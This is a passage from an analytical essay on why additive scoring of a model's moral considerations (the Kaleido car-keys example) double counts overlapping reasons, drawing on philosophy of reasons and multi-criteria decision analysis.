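Two controls are worth adding. Rescoring the original list without any insertion would show whether the scores vary from run to run. Inserting a new and weighty consideration, which ought to move the total, would catch a system that ignores all additions and would otherwise get a perfect result. For Kaleido, it would also help to insert the paraphrase before the similarity filter to test the whole system, and separately after the filter to test the sum alone.

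With a plain sum, much of the result is predictable. If a paraphrase gets the same score as the original item, adding it flips the verdict exactly when the item points against the verdict and weighs more than the margin. In the car-keys case with one autonomy item, paraphrasing autonomy flips the verdict and paraphrasing either supporting item doesn't, so the flip rate is one in three. For the biking list, it is zero in eight. The rate depends heavily on how close the test cases are, so a low rate on easy cases would mean little. MoralChoice's 680 high-ambiguity scenarios would be a harder test.

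There seems to be no published test of this kind on a language model's list of considerations. Several studies from 2026 come close, but they change the description of the case or the presentation of the options:

- *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) edits the dilemma itself. One edit has the narrator say that all their friends think they were wrong, and leaves the events as they were. Another has the narrator admit that the behaviour is part of a pattern, which is arguably new moral information and not just a change of framing.
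- *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) inserts material that should have no bearing on the judgment. It finds significant effects, which are less predictable in longer scenarios. A distractor should have no weight at all, while a repeated concern has weight that the total already includes, so a model could be good at ignoring one and bad at discounting the other.
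- *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) proposes comparing verdicts on matched paraphrases of a situation, with a separate check that the paraphrases are morally equivalent. This replaces one wording with another, whereas the insertion test keeps both.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) checks whether verdicts on MoralChoice stay the same when the order of the options is reversed. It treats this as a measure of consistency only, and uses other measures to assess the quality of the judgments. The insertion test also measures only consistency. If the first son's list already has all three autonomy items, adding a fourth leaves the wrong verdict unchanged.

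## When several reasons carry only one weight

Someone who likes red things is looking at an item in a shop. That the item is red is a reason to buy it, and so is the fact that it is bright red, but the two together don't give the shopper twice as much reason to buy. Hawthorne and Magidor (2018), in *Reflections on the Ideology of Reasons*, use this example against the whole idea of weighing reasons. (A reason here is a fact that counts for or against an act, which is what an item on Kaleido's list is supposed to express.)

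Hawthorne and Magidor criticize the balancing model, which puts the reasons for an act in one pan of a scale and the reasons against it in the other. The verdict depends on which pan sinks and how far. Additive aggregation is the same model with numbers. Both assume that each reason adds its own weight regardless of which other reasons are present, but "red" and "bright red" don't do that. Hawthorne and Magidor think this discredits the model. Other philosophers keep it and ask which reasons should be weighed.

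### Three ways for true reasons to overlap

In the simplest cases, the reasons differ only in grain, meaning how much detail each one includes. Suppose a treat would make a dog called Pearl very happy. Then it would also make her happy, it would make a sentient creature happy and, if today is Tuesday, it would make a sentient creature happy on a Tuesday. These are four different facts, and anyone could sensibly cite any of them in favour of the treat. But if the harm to Pearl's cholesterol slightly outweighs her pleasure, describing that pleasure in three more ways can't change the verdict.

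In other cases, two facts describe different ways of achieving the same good. For example, pressing a button will give Bill two vaccines against the same disease. Either one protects him fully, and having both does no extra good or harm. The fact that the button gives him the first vaccine is a reason to press it, and so is the fact that it gives him the second, but the two together are no stronger a case than either alone. Neither fact is a paraphrase of the other, since they are about different vaccines.

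In the third kind, called alternative grounds, a single fact rightly counts twice. Suppose going to the shop will let you buy doughnuts, and you and your mother will each enjoy eating one. The fact about buying doughnuts overlaps with your enjoyment and with hers, but the two enjoyments are separate. If your mother rings to say she doesn't want a doughnut, her part of the reason disappears and yours is untouched. Treating the purchase as a single heavy reason would miss the difference between this and your own appetite fading a little.

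A scored list can undercount an item that matters for more than one reason, which is the opposite error to double counting. If the son has promised his mother that he will keep his father from driving at night, "Hiding the keys keeps him off the road" matters both for other people's safety and for the promise. A list with only this item may give it too little weight, because no item can contribute more than 1.

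### Load-bearing and derivative reasons

Some defenders of the balancing model explain all three kinds by distinguishing load-bearing reasons, which have weight of their own, from derivative reasons, which are reasons only because of their relation to a load-bearing one and so add no weight. In Bill's case, the load-bearing reason is plausibly that the button vaccinates him, and each vaccine matters only as a way of doing that. In the doughnut case, your enjoyment and your mother's are both load-bearing, and the purchase derives from both. On this account, the balancing model works as long as we weigh only load-bearing reasons.

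Derivative reasons are still reasons. Someone who pressed the button can truthfully justify doing so by saying that it gave Bill the first vaccine. A list of reasons can therefore explain a verdict well even when adding their scores would double count.

When several facts carry only one weight between them, sometimes the more general fact carries it and sometimes the more specific one does. Suppose you have promised to make somebody smile, and squirting water at Jack would make Jill smile. The fact that Jill would smile is more basic, because it makes it true that somebody would smile. But you promised only that somebody would smile, so the more general fact carries the weight. A rule of always keeping the narrower item, or always the broader one, will therefore sometimes keep the wrong one.

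Some overlaps don't fit the pattern so neatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of two reasons not to shoot Vic, that it would cause him pain and that it would cause him severe pain. Neither seems to be a reason because of the other, and yet they overlap. (One could reply that the real load-bearing reason is the amount of pain, in which case neither description quite captures it.)

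Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, discusses the same pair and proposes adding only the non-redundant weight of basic reasons. He compares overlapping reasons to parts of a phone. The top 60% and bottom 60% share the middle 20%, so adding them counts the middle twice, and one has to subtract it once, as in the inclusion-exclusion formula. For scored lists, his proposal is more useful than a strict division into reasons that carry weight and derivative reasons, because it also covers partial overlap, as between autonomy and dignity. But someone still has to determine how much of the weight is redundant, and Tucker leaves that to theories about what matters morally.

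### Testing by removing a fact

A general sign that two contributions are distinct is that different facts would defeat them, as the phone call from your mother illustrates. The variations on the candy case, where the baby slept through the theft or never owned the candy, relied on the same idea.

Bill's vaccines show that the test should measure how far the total support falls when one item is removed, not whether the other item is still true. If the first vial turns out to be empty, the button still gives Bill the second vaccine, and the case for pressing it is exactly as strong as before. So the fact that one item survives without the other doesn't show that they were two separate reasons.

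In the notation of the previous section, defeating A while B stays in place should lower the total on that side by

w(A and B) − w(B) = w(A) − o(A, B)

If A is defeated, the total should fall by all of w(A) when A and B are separate, and not at all when A merely repeats B. For example, dignity has a weight of 0.50 but shares 0.30 of it with autonomy, so defeating dignity alone should lower the total by only 0.20. The total here is a careful judge's view of how strong the case is. A system's plain sum can't be used for this test, because it always falls by the full score of whichever item one deletes.

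It also matters how a reason is defeated. Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?* illustrates a standard distinction with examples about belief. John, who is generally reliable, tells you that water is H₂O. If Sam, who is even more reliable, says that it isn't, his testimony is a rebutting defeater, a stronger reason on the other side. If Sally says that John is unreliable about chemistry, her testimony is an undercutting defeater, which stops John's testimony from supporting the belief.

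Only undercutting helps to tell whether two moral considerations are distinct. If a school party will be walking along the road tonight, that outweighs both the father's autonomy and his right to self-determination, so it doesn't help us tell whether the two are the same. If he asked his son last week to take the keys whenever he insisted on driving in the dark, that request might remove one of the objections to taking them, and we can then ask whether the other remains.

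### Clusters of facts

On a rival view, the weight belongs to a group of facts rather than to any one of them. Fogal and Worsnip, in *What the Cluster View Can Do for You*, give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. It is raining, you have to go out, you have an important meeting, you don't want wet clothes, the umbrella would keep them dry, and something bad might happen if you turned up wet. They think it is silly to ask which of these facts is *the* reason. Together, the facts support taking the umbrella, but most of them would support little or nothing alone. Which one people mention depends mainly on what the listener already knows. The fact that the umbrella is stylish belongs to a different "strain" of support.

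Fogal's earlier paper *Reasons, Reason, and Context* approaches the subject through grammar, distinguishing the countable noun in "many reasons to lie" from the uncountable one in "lots of reason to lie". Fogal compares the pair to "lights" and "light", since reasons are sources of reason just as lights are sources of light. The comparison suits additive lists because counting lamps is a poor way to estimate a room's brightness. Kaleido's sum came close to counting reasons this way in the biking example.

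Both views imply that one concern should have one weight, but they lead to different corrections. If a single fact carries the weight, one can keep it and delete the rest. On the cluster view, there may be no such fact. The danger to other road users, for example, depends on the father's poor night vision, on its being dark, and on there being people on the road, and there is little danger without all three. A list that scores "poor night vision" and "busy roads" separately counts one danger twice, but deleting either leaves the explanation incomplete. It would be better to combine them into one item.

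A fair objection to the cluster view is that something has to determine which facts belong to which cluster. If facts belong together because they all bear on whether somebody gets hurt, then avoiding injury looks very much like a reason that itself carries weight. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to know how many weights to add.

### What makes a reason load-bearing

To count weights, one needs to know where one concern ends and the next begins. Philosophers disagree about where to look for the answer.

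On value-based theories, the reasons that carry weight are facts about which valuable outcomes an act would promote, and on desire-based theories they are facts about which desired outcomes it would promote. This makes the reasons fairly easy to count, because we can count the outcomes. If pressing a button gives Bill two vaccines against the same disease, it promotes one outcome. If it vaccinates both Bill and Bob, or vaccinates Bill against two different diseases, it promotes two.

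But values and desires can overlap too. It is good that Pearl is very happy, good that she is happy, and good that someone is happy, and we can't add these goods together any more than we could add the reasons. The theory may therefore have only moved the problem from reasons to values and desires.

Value theorists can reply that they already need an account of basic values to explain how the goodness of everything else depends on them, and that this account will also settle how reasons overlap. Desire theorists can say that whether you want Pearl to be happy or just want some dog to be happy is a psychological fact, and that we already need such facts to predict what you will do. Both replies are reasonable but incomplete. A person can have two overlapping desires without having twice as much reason to satisfy them. And some weighty reasons, such as those for giving to charity, seem to be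 about expected good in general, so they may not match any basic value.

Other philosophers take reasons as basic rather than defining them in terms of values or desires. They can still use general principles to explain which reasons are load-bearing, but it is hard to decide how broad those principles should be. Suppose the principle is that we have a load-bearing reason to do whatever prevents the suffering of a sentient being. If the button vaccinates both Bill and Bob, both vaccinations derive from this single reason, so helping two people weighs no more than helping one. Applying the principle to each individual separately solves this, but then Bill's vaccines against two different diseases count as one reason, because both prevent his suffering. One can keep narrowing the principle, but may eventually count the same consideration more than once.

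This can look like adjusting the theory until it gives the answers one wanted. Its defenders say that our judgments about particular overlaps are legitimate evidence about which principles are true. They can also accept the other camp's claim that values determine which reasons carry the weight, while denying that this is what it means to be a reason. That seems fair, but neither side offers a theory that one could apply mechanically to a list to find the overlaps, so the judgments about overlap have to come first.

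One could treat it as a brute fact that some reasons add up and others don't. Nair objects that this leaves general patterns unexplained, such as the apparent fact that anything that undercuts two reasons separately also undercuts them together. This is a good objection to a philosophical theory, but someone checking a model's list may not need the explanation, provided that different people roughly agree on which items overlap.

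The case of Bill and Bob also shows that two considerations can each overlap with a third without overlapping with each other. "Prevents suffering" overlaps with Bill's vaccination and with Bob's, but the two vaccinations are separate. In the car-keys case, a general "safety" item would likewise overlap with the father's safety and with other people's. Grouping everything connected by a chain of overlaps would count the father and the other road users as a single concern.

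### Reasons that interact without overlapping

The combined weight of several reasons can also differ from the sum of their separate weights when no reason on the list repeats another. In an example that Henry Prakken and John Horty made well known, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run. Together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain makes the heat more bearable.

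The arithmetic confirms that this can't be overlap. Say that heat alone has a weight of 6 against running, rain alone has 5, and the two together have 4. The inclusion-exclusion formula would need

4 = 6 + 5 − o

so the shared weight *o* would be 7. But the overlap can't exceed the smaller weight, which is 5, so it could bring the joint weight down to 6 and no further. Anything lower needs another explanation.

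According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common response is that heat and rain are both derivative reasons against running. On this view, the basic reason is how miserable the run would be, which one can estimate directly for hot, wet weather without adding separate scores for heat and rain. Nair is less sure what the basic reasons are, since rain might fundamentally be a reason to avoid being out in it, but he agrees that heat and rain aren't basic reasons against running.

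Tucker's case is harder to explain this way. Helping Bert alone has a weight of 10, and so does helping Ernie alone, but helping both has a weight of only 18 because each extra person helped adds less. Bert's benefit is not part of Ernie's, even though setting the overlap at 2 would make the formula fit. Tucker's explanation is that each benefit reduces the other's weight to 9, and the two reduced weights are then added. If the two considerations shared a concern, the shortfall could be the same, but the remedy would be different. Merging Bert's and Ernie's benefits into "someone benefits" would leave out one of the people.

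Reasons can also fail to add up when they favor goals that are incompatible. In Nair's example, a bridge has a $25 toll, which is a reason of weight 25 not to cross. On the other side, a film is a reason of weight 20 to cross, and a restaurant is a reason of weight 15. Neither is worth the toll alone, but together they weigh 35, so it makes sense to cross. Now suppose the film's only showing is at the same time as the restaurant's only seating. The film and the meal are as different as before, but you can't have both, so the two reasons together are no stronger than the film alone.

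Lists of moral reasons could easily include benefits that can't occur together, because acts such as hiding car keys are mostly means to something else. A model might list two benefits of hiding a father's keys, that he will get an early night and that he will stay up playing cards with his grandchildren. Each is plausible, and a check for similar wording wouldn't flag them, but he can't do both on the same evening.

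Nair proposes that only non-derivative reasons reliably add up, but he admits that this leaves a problem. In the original bridge case, the reasons for crossing both derive from what is on the other side, so the proposal doesn't yet explain why they add up when the times don't clash. He suggests allowing reasons for different acts to combine if one can do both acts, perhaps discounted by how likely the second act is given the first, but the details are unfinished.

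The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers universally reject the view that reasons always combine by simple addition, which is how Kaleido's formula combines them. The version of the view that Tucker defends adds only fundamental reasons that don't overlap, and only after adjusting their weights for context.

### Autonomy, the right to self-determination and the duty of respect

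It remains to ask how many load-bearing reasons these three items express in the car-keys case.

If the son owes the duty to his father, then on Hohfeld's account of rights and duties, it is the same relation as the father's claim against him. Whatever cancels the claim, such as the father's permission, also cancels the duty. The claim and the duty therefore share one weight.

Whether the right adds anything to the value is more controversial. On Joseph Raz's interest theory, a person has a right when some aspect of their well-being is important enough to put other people under a duty. The father's right then derives from his interest in running his own life, and the three items count as one. Raz added that a right can matter more than the holder's own interest would suggest, because it also serves other people. Free speech for journalists, for example, benefits their readers. If old people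 in general feel more secure when relatives can't simply take their keys, that is a further consideration, but it should be listed as a benefit to them rather than to the father.

Frances Kamm, Thomas Nagel and Warren Quinn have defended a different view, on which rights express a person's status. Roughly, the father's life is his own to direct, and others must respect this whether or not doing so is good for him. On such a view, the right can have weight of its own.

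An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some support to the view that a right can carry weight beyond the interest it protects. It seems wrong to kill one innocent person to save two strangers, though perhaps permissible to do it to save a billion. If the right to life had only the weight of the victim's interest in staying alive, the two strangers' interests should outweigh it. An interest theorist can reply that the extra weight comes from people's strong interest in being secure against being killed to save others.

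Removing facts one at a time also suggests two weights. Suppose the father finds decisions a burden and would be happier if his family made them. His interest in deciding for himself is then weaker, but taking his keys behind his back still seems to wrong him. Or suppose he gave his son permission last month to take the keys, and tonight he badly wants to drive. The permission may cancel his right, but having his plans overruled is still bad for him. These cases aren't decisive, because on Raz's theory rights rest on interests people have in general, so a right can persist when its holder has little interest in exercising it. The test is better at finding separate weights when people already agree on the underlying theory.

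Instead of adding weight, the duty might exclude other reasons. Raz argued that some reasons are exclusionary, meaning they are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose you promise your partner to spend a bonus with only your daughter's good in mind. Your enjoyment of coffee is still a reason to buy an espresso machine, but the promise bars you from acting on it. The duty to respect the father's choices could similarly bar his son from acting for the father's own good, but not from acting on the danger to other people. The father's health, worth 0.42, would then drop out, and the total would be 0.76 − 0.72 = +0.04. Neither counting the duty as a further −0.72 nor merging it with the others gives this near tie. Exclusionary reasons are disputed, though, partly because they can require people to act against the balance of reasons.

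Merging the interest, the right and the duty into one weight assumes that the right has no weight beyond that of the interest it protects, and that the duty adds no further weight. Adding all three assumes that each has separate weight, which is much less plausible, since an interest theory supports one weight here and a status theory supports two at most.

Someone who merges the items can reach the right verdict without refuting the status theory. With the objection counted once, the scores favoured hiding the keys by 0.46. The merge gives the wrong verdict only if the father's right has a separate weight of more than 0.46, about two-thirds of the 0.72 that the model's scores gave it.

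## What decision analysis requires of an additive score

Decision analysts also have to decide which concerns get a score of their own, usually for choices such as where to build a road or which drug to develop. Their method, multi-criteria decision analysis, compares options on several criteria at once. The standard formula is

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where each *v* is an option's score on one criterion, typically from 0 to 100, and each *w* is that criterion's weight. The weights sum to 1. Kaleido's formula looks much the same, with relevance as the weight and valence as the score.

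The classic text is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published in 1976. (They had circulated the manuscript for comments as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975).) They held that a set of criteria should be:

- Complete: it covers every important aspect of the decision.
- Operational: people can use it to assess real options.
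- Decomposable: analysts can split the assessment into smaller parts.
- Non-redundant: no two criteria count the same effect.
- Minimal: it is as small as the problem allows.

Non-redundancy is a property of the whole set of criteria, so checking them one at a time cannot establish it. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005), by Keeney and Robin Gregory, gives a separate list of requirements for single measures, which should each be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. "Autonomy" and "right to self-determination" could both meet all five requirements and still be the same concern.

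### What the UK manual tells analysts to check

The British government's manual for its own officials, the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), recommends writing down candidate criteria freely and checking the list afterwards. Most analyses end up with between six and twenty. Four of the checks bear on overlap:

- Redundancy: remove duplicates and unimportant criteria. Analysts may also drop a criterion on which every option performs equally well, but cautiously, because someone may add a new option later that performs differently.
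- Independence of preferences: ask whether one can score the options on this criterion without knowing their scores on the others.
- Double counting: look for one effect that appears under two headings.
- Size: keep the list no longer than it needs to be. If the criteria have no explicit weights, the number of criteria on a topic should roughly match its importance, because people who scan the table will be swayed by the count.

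The last point applies to Kaleido too, since its relevance scores are often so close together that they hardly work as weights.

According to the Department for Communities and Local Government, public bodies are especially prone to double counting because they want to show how a policy affects different groups. The department's manual allows the same effect to appear twice when this helps people understand the decision. Tables in transport appraisals, for example, sometimes list both the number of accidents avoided and the money saved by avoiding them. One of the two must be removed before anyone uses the table to choose an option. Derivative reasons likewise help to explain a verdict without adding weight to it.

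Some apparent double counting is harmless. A drug company might score new compounds on commercial value and on unmet medical need, which seem to measure the same thing because serious, widespread diseases also make for large markets. The manual's test is to imagine two compounds that match in every way, including cost and earnings, except that A meets a greater medical need than B. If the company prefers A, medical need has some value beyond the money. It might serve the company's mission of extending life, or help it recruit good scientists. A maker of generic drugs might be indifferent, and then it should keep only one of the criteria. The manual concludes that no objective test can establish whether two criteria are redundant without reference to what the organisation values.

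### When scores can be added

Suppose Anna is choosing between two flats that both cost £1,000 a month. One has an extra room and the other has a commute ten minutes shorter, and she prefers the one with the extra room. If her choices between size and commute always stay the same when the flats' shared rent changes, say to £1,300, then size and commute are together preferentially independent of rent.

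In general, let Y be some of the criteria and Z the rest. Y is preferentially independent of Z when, for all levels y and y′ of Y and all levels z and z′ of Z,

(y, z) ≽ (y′, z) implies (y, z′) ≽ (y′, z′)

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". The criteria are mutually preferentially independent if this holds for every way of dividing them into Y and Z. The UK's Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), gives analysts a practical sign that it fails: someone is reluctant to state a preference on one criterion because "it depends" on another.

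Mutual preferential independence is the main condition in a theorem about when an additive score can represent someone's preferences. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a version of it in 1960. The conditions are:

1. The person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are transitive (if *a* is at least as good as *b*, and *b* as *c*, then *a* is at least as good as *c*).
2. At least three criteria matter, in the sense that changing each one sometimes changes how good an option is.
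3. The criteria are mutually preferentially independent.
4. Preferences are continuous, so tiny changes in an option don't produce sudden jumps in how it compares with others.

Under these conditions there are functions v₁ to vₙ, one for each criterion, such that

x ≽ y if and only if v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + … + vₙ(yₙ)

The functions already include the weights. Other versions of the theorem replace continuity with two conditions, solvability and the Archimedean condition. Solvability means that if a larger flat would beat its rival and a smaller one would lose to it, some size in between would make the two equally good. The Archimedean condition means that enough small, equal improvements on one criterion outweigh any fixed loss on another. Some moral views reject the Archimedean condition. For example, someone who thinks that no amount of convenience could outweigh a death can't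 express this with a sum of ordinary numbers, unless the amount of convenience has a limit.

The theorem says that the values assigned to quantities add up, not the quantities themselves. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* describes a person who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. A fixed value per garment can't explain this, because three more pairs of trousers would then be worth more than three jackets. An additive score can explain it by giving three pairs of trousers a value of 5, six pairs a value of 6 and three jackets a value of 4. Three pairs of trousers then score 5 against 4 for three jackets, and three of each score 9 against 6 for six pairs of trousers.

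The theorem also concerns only the order of the options. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that taking exponentials turns the sum into a product and leaves the ranking unchanged. To say how much better one option is than another, analysts need further assumptions about the strength of preferences. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) finds published papers that justify an additive score by citing preferential independence without mentioning those assumptions. So even if moral considerations met all four conditions, the theorem would not justify reading a total of 0.92 as twice as strong a case as 0.46.

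### What two criteria need

With only two criteria, mutual preferential independence is a much weaker condition. It requires only that the preferred direction on each criterion doesn't depend on the other, which isn't enough for an additive score.

Imagine that our shopper values every garment at 1, plus an extra 1 for every suit that a jacket and a pair of trousers make together. More trousers are always better, however many jackets there are, and more jackets are always better too. The two criteria are therefore mutually preferentially independent. But consider three comparisons:

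| First wardrobe | Worth | Second wardrobe | Worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 jackets, no trousers | 4 | 1 jacket, 2 pairs of trousers | 4 |
| 6 jackets, 2 pairs of trousers | 10 | 4 jackets, 3 pairs of trousers | 10 |
| 6 jackets, no trousers | 6 | 1 jacket, 3 pairs of trousers | 5 |

If the wardrobes had additive scores, the first two ties would imply a third. Adding the two equations and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves "6 jackets, no trousers" equal to "1 jacket, 3 pairs of trousers". The shopper isn't indifferent between those, so no additive score fits the shopper's preferences.

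With only two criteria, an additive score therefore also requires the Thomsen condition, which rules out cases like this one. The condition requires the third tie to hold whenever the first two do. With three or more criteria, mutual preferential independence rules out such cases by itself, because it also covers trade-offs between pairs of criteria. If the shopper's budget were a third criterion, for example, the amount of money worth giving up for trousers would depend on the number of jackets, and the independence check would fail.

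### Redundancy, dependence and correlation

People often say that criteria "overlap" or "aren't independent" when they mean one of three quite different things:

| Pair of criteria | Do their levels move together? | Does preference on one depend on the other? | Do they express one concern? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents avoided, money saved by avoiding them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Colour of the wine, main course | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
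| Price of a flat, its size | Yes | Usually not | No |

Only the first pair is redundant. In the second, many people prefer white wine with fish and red with meat, so a wine has no fixed score to add to the food's score. *Evaluation and Decision Models*, by Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, uses this as its example of preferential dependence. In the third pair, larger flats tend to cost more, but a buyer who wants both to have space and to save money has two concerns, and dropping either would be a mistake.

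Bouyssou and colleagues also describe a real case of correlated criteria. In 1993 a Belgian engineering student called Thierry was choosing among 14 second-hand cars. He measured acceleration by the time a car took to cover a kilometre from a standstill, and "pick-up" by the time it took starting at 40 km/h in fifth gear. Powerful engines help with both, and the correlation across his 14 cars is about 0.47. But he wanted acceleration for races and pick-up for driving in town. The Alfa 33 and the Mitsubishi Galant both took 30.2 seconds from a standstill, but in the fifth-gear test the Alfa took 41.6 seconds and the Galant 36.9, so a table with only the first measure would have hidden a difference he cared about.

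The risks to the father and to other road users are correlated in the same way, since poor night vision raises both and a quiet road lowers both.

Moral considerations can be preferentially dependent too. Suppose the son thinks his father may risk his own life but loses some of his claim to be left alone once he endangers other people. If nobody else is at risk, the son would rather respect his father's choice than protect his health. If other people are at risk to the same degree whatever the son does, he would rather protect his father's health. The trade-off between control and health then depends on a third consideration, the risk to other people, so no additive score represents the son's view, even if every concern is on the list exactly once.

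For cases like this, the Department for Communities and Local Government suggests two fairly simple repairs to try before a more complicated formula, such as the Choquet integral, which gives weights to groups of criteria. Analysts can combine the dependent criteria into one, or they can set a minimum standard and reject every option that falls below it. The son might refuse any option that leaves strangers in serious danger, then weigh control against health among the rest. This works only if his preferences are stable above the minimum, so he would have to check them again.

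Analysts sometimes ignore interactions between criteria. In *Proper and improper uses of MCDA methods in energy systems analysis*, Cinelli, Burgherr and colleagues (2022) reviewed 56 case studies and judged that close to 60% had not used the most suitable method, in some cases because the analysts ignored fairly obvious interactions. The reviewers based this judgment on their own software for recommending methods, so other experts might reach a different figure.

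### Why an independence check can miss a repeat

The Department for Communities and Local Government claims that checking for independence will also reveal double counting. It argues that if two criteria reflect the same value, anyone scoring options on the second will want to look at the scores for the first.

That may well happen when people score by judgement and notice that they are making the same judgement twice. But the manual's question doesn't reliably detect repeats. Suppose Anna's table has two columns for floor area, one in square metres and one in square feet. She can fill in either without looking at the other, so both pass. Kaleido's items always pass, because the model scores them separately. A criterion can also fail the question without repeating another, as in the wine and food example.

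A criterion that repeats another cannot even be tested for independence. To test whether Anna's preferences about square metres depend on square feet, we would have to offer her two flats that differ in square metres but have the same area in square feet, and no such flats exist. The theorem assumes that the levels of different criteria can be combined freely, and repeats violate that assumption.

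The algebra raises no alarm either. If two criteria always have the same score *v*, their joint contribution is

w₁v + w₂v = (w₁ + w₂)v

We can infer the sum of the two weights from Anna's choices, but not how it is split between them. If floor area deserves a weight of 0.6, then splits of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.5 and 0.1 all rank the flats identically and correctly. An additive score can therefore repeat a criterion and still be accurate. It goes wrong when someone gives each column the full 0.6, as though the other weren't there. Kaleido double-counts autonomy and self-determination in this way.

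Criteria can also coincide by accident. If every available flat near the station is also near a good school, we can't tell from those flats whether Anna cares about trains, schools or both. But she can imagine a flat near the station with no school nearby and say what she thinks of it. The test with the two drug compounds relies on the same kind of imagined comparison, which makes it a better check for double counting than the question about separate scoring. If nobody can describe an option that varies one criterion alone, that is good evidence that the two are the same. Even if somebody can, we still need to ask whether anyone would care about the difference.

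### Asking why an objective matters

Keeney developed another way to find repeats, most fully in his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*. He distinguishes fundamental objectives, which the decision-maker cares about for their own sake in the decision at hand, from means objectives, which matter because they help to achieve something else. To classify an objective, the analyst asks why it matters. It is probably a means if the reason is another objective, and probably fundamental if it simply matters. Only fundamental objectives should have scores, since scoring a means as well as its end counts the end twice.

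The Government Analysis Function applies the distinction to a fictional training centre. The objective "Maximise training capacity" can have separate scores for indoor and outdoor capacity, because these are different kinds of capacity the centre needs. It shouldn't also have a score for the number of trainers, because hiring trainers is only one way to increase capacity.

In the car-keys case, suppose the model has added one more item, keeping the father off the road tonight. The answers might go as follows:

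| Item | Why does it matter? | Its own score? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the father off the road tonight | He might hurt himself or someone else | No |
| Safety of other road users | It just does | Yes |
| The father's health | It just does | Yes |
| Autonomy | It is his life to run | Yes |
| Duty to respect a person's choices | The choice is his to make | No |
| Right to self-determination | Either his interest in deciding for himself, or his status as a person | Depends on the theory of rights |

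Asking "Why does this matter?" works well for the first item, keeping the father off the road, which is an ordinary means to fewer crashes. The question also removes the son's duty from the list, although the duty isn't a means in quite Keeney's sense, since it exists because of his father's autonomy and doesn't cause it. Asking the question about the right to self-determination brings back the disagreement between interest and status theories but can't resolve it.

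The analyst should stop asking why each objective matters at the level where the options still differ on the objectives and people can say how well each option does on them. If the son asks why autonomy matters, he may answer that people who run their own lives are happier, and that happiness is part of a good life. Safety is part of a good life too. After two more questions, the whole list could collapse into "what is best overall", which leaves no separate objectives to weigh.

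A hierarchy of objectives also helps with general items. The Government Analysis Function scores only the objectives at the tips of the hierarchy, because progress on a broad objective is the combined progress on its parts. For the speeding driver whose list had both "Safety" and a "Right to safety", "Safety" could become a heading with one entry for the people in the car and another for everyone else, so that each risk counts once.

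Analysts often draw such relations as a map first, with arrows from means to ends, and then take their criteria from the end points. Rodrigues, Montibeller and colleagues, in *Modelling Multicriteria Value Interactions with Reasoning Maps*, object that the additive score loses the interactions recorded in the map, and that in fields such as healthcare the people involved may refuse to give up their indicators. They instead keep the map and score options along its links with a formula that allows interactions. This would be a lot of work for a moral list of eight items, but drawing the map alone might be useful, since the son would have to say which of his considerations he thinks depend on which others.

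### Comparing options and judging a single act

A decision analyst uses scores to compare at least two options, while Kaleido computes a moral sum for a single act and checks whether it is above or below zero.

For comparisons, the zero point is arbitrary. The additive theorem fixes the functions only up to a common unit and a separate constant for each criterion. As Bouyssou and colleagues note, moving the origin of a scale adds the same amount to every option and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it can change the sign of one option's total. Take the car-keys scores with each concern counted once, and say that leaving the keys alone scores zero throughout:

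| | Hide the keys | Leave them | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scale | +0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Road-safety scores lowered by 0.50 for both | −0.04 | −0.50 | 0.46 |

Hiding the keys wins by the same margin in both rows, but someone who looked only at the first column would get opposite verdicts.

A score for a single act therefore needs a meaningful zero. Decision analysts also need one when they choose a portfolio of projects rather than a single project. In that case, the Government Analysis Function requires zero to mean "no value" and suggests placing it at the level that would deserve no investment. For a moral list, the natural zero is a consideration that counts neither for nor against the act compared with not doing it. Kaleido's "supports" and "opposes" labels partly meet this need. Its "either" label is less clear because it doesn't distinguish indifference from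 conflict.

Analysts also define a range for every criterion, such as from a 1% chance of a crash tonight down to no chance. Without a range, according to the Government Analysis Function, people tend to give safety a huge weight because the word sounds important, even if the options hardly differ in safety. The usual remedy is swing weighting, in which people judge how much it matters to go from the worst level to the best. Kaleido's relevance scores aren't tied to ranges, so they can't be weights in the analyst's sense.

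The son could get closer to a proper analysis by scoring "hide the keys" and "leave the keys" on one shared list, with a stated range for each item. The arbitrary constants would then cancel, but a concern that appears three times would still count three times toward the difference between the options.

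## Setting the weights for the whole list at once

Anna's two columns for floor area did no harm as long as their weights added up to the right weight for floor area. Likewise, the father's objection to losing his car keys should get 0.72 in total. The sum is +0.46, the correct result, whether autonomy, the right to self-determination and the duty of respect each get 0.24 or autonomy gets 0.72 and the other two get nothing. On this argument, the mistake is scoring each item alone, and setting all the weights together fixes it without anyone having to delete repeats.

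This works for complete repeats, because autonomy can now weigh 0.72 on one list and 0.24 on another. It works less well when one overlapping item can occur without the other. Suppose one button gives Bill both vaccines and two other buttons each give him a different one. Each button protects him fully, so each should score 1. But if each vaccine has a weight of 1, the button that gives both scores 2, and if each has a weight of 0.5, the single-vaccine buttons score only 0.5. No fixed pair of weights fits all three buttons. This matters less for a system like Kaleido that judges one act at a time, since its weights only have to suit that act.

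### Swing weighting

Decision analysts usually set weights jointly by swing weighting. In the version that the Government Analysis Function recommends, the people making the decision:

1. State the worst and best level of each criterion.
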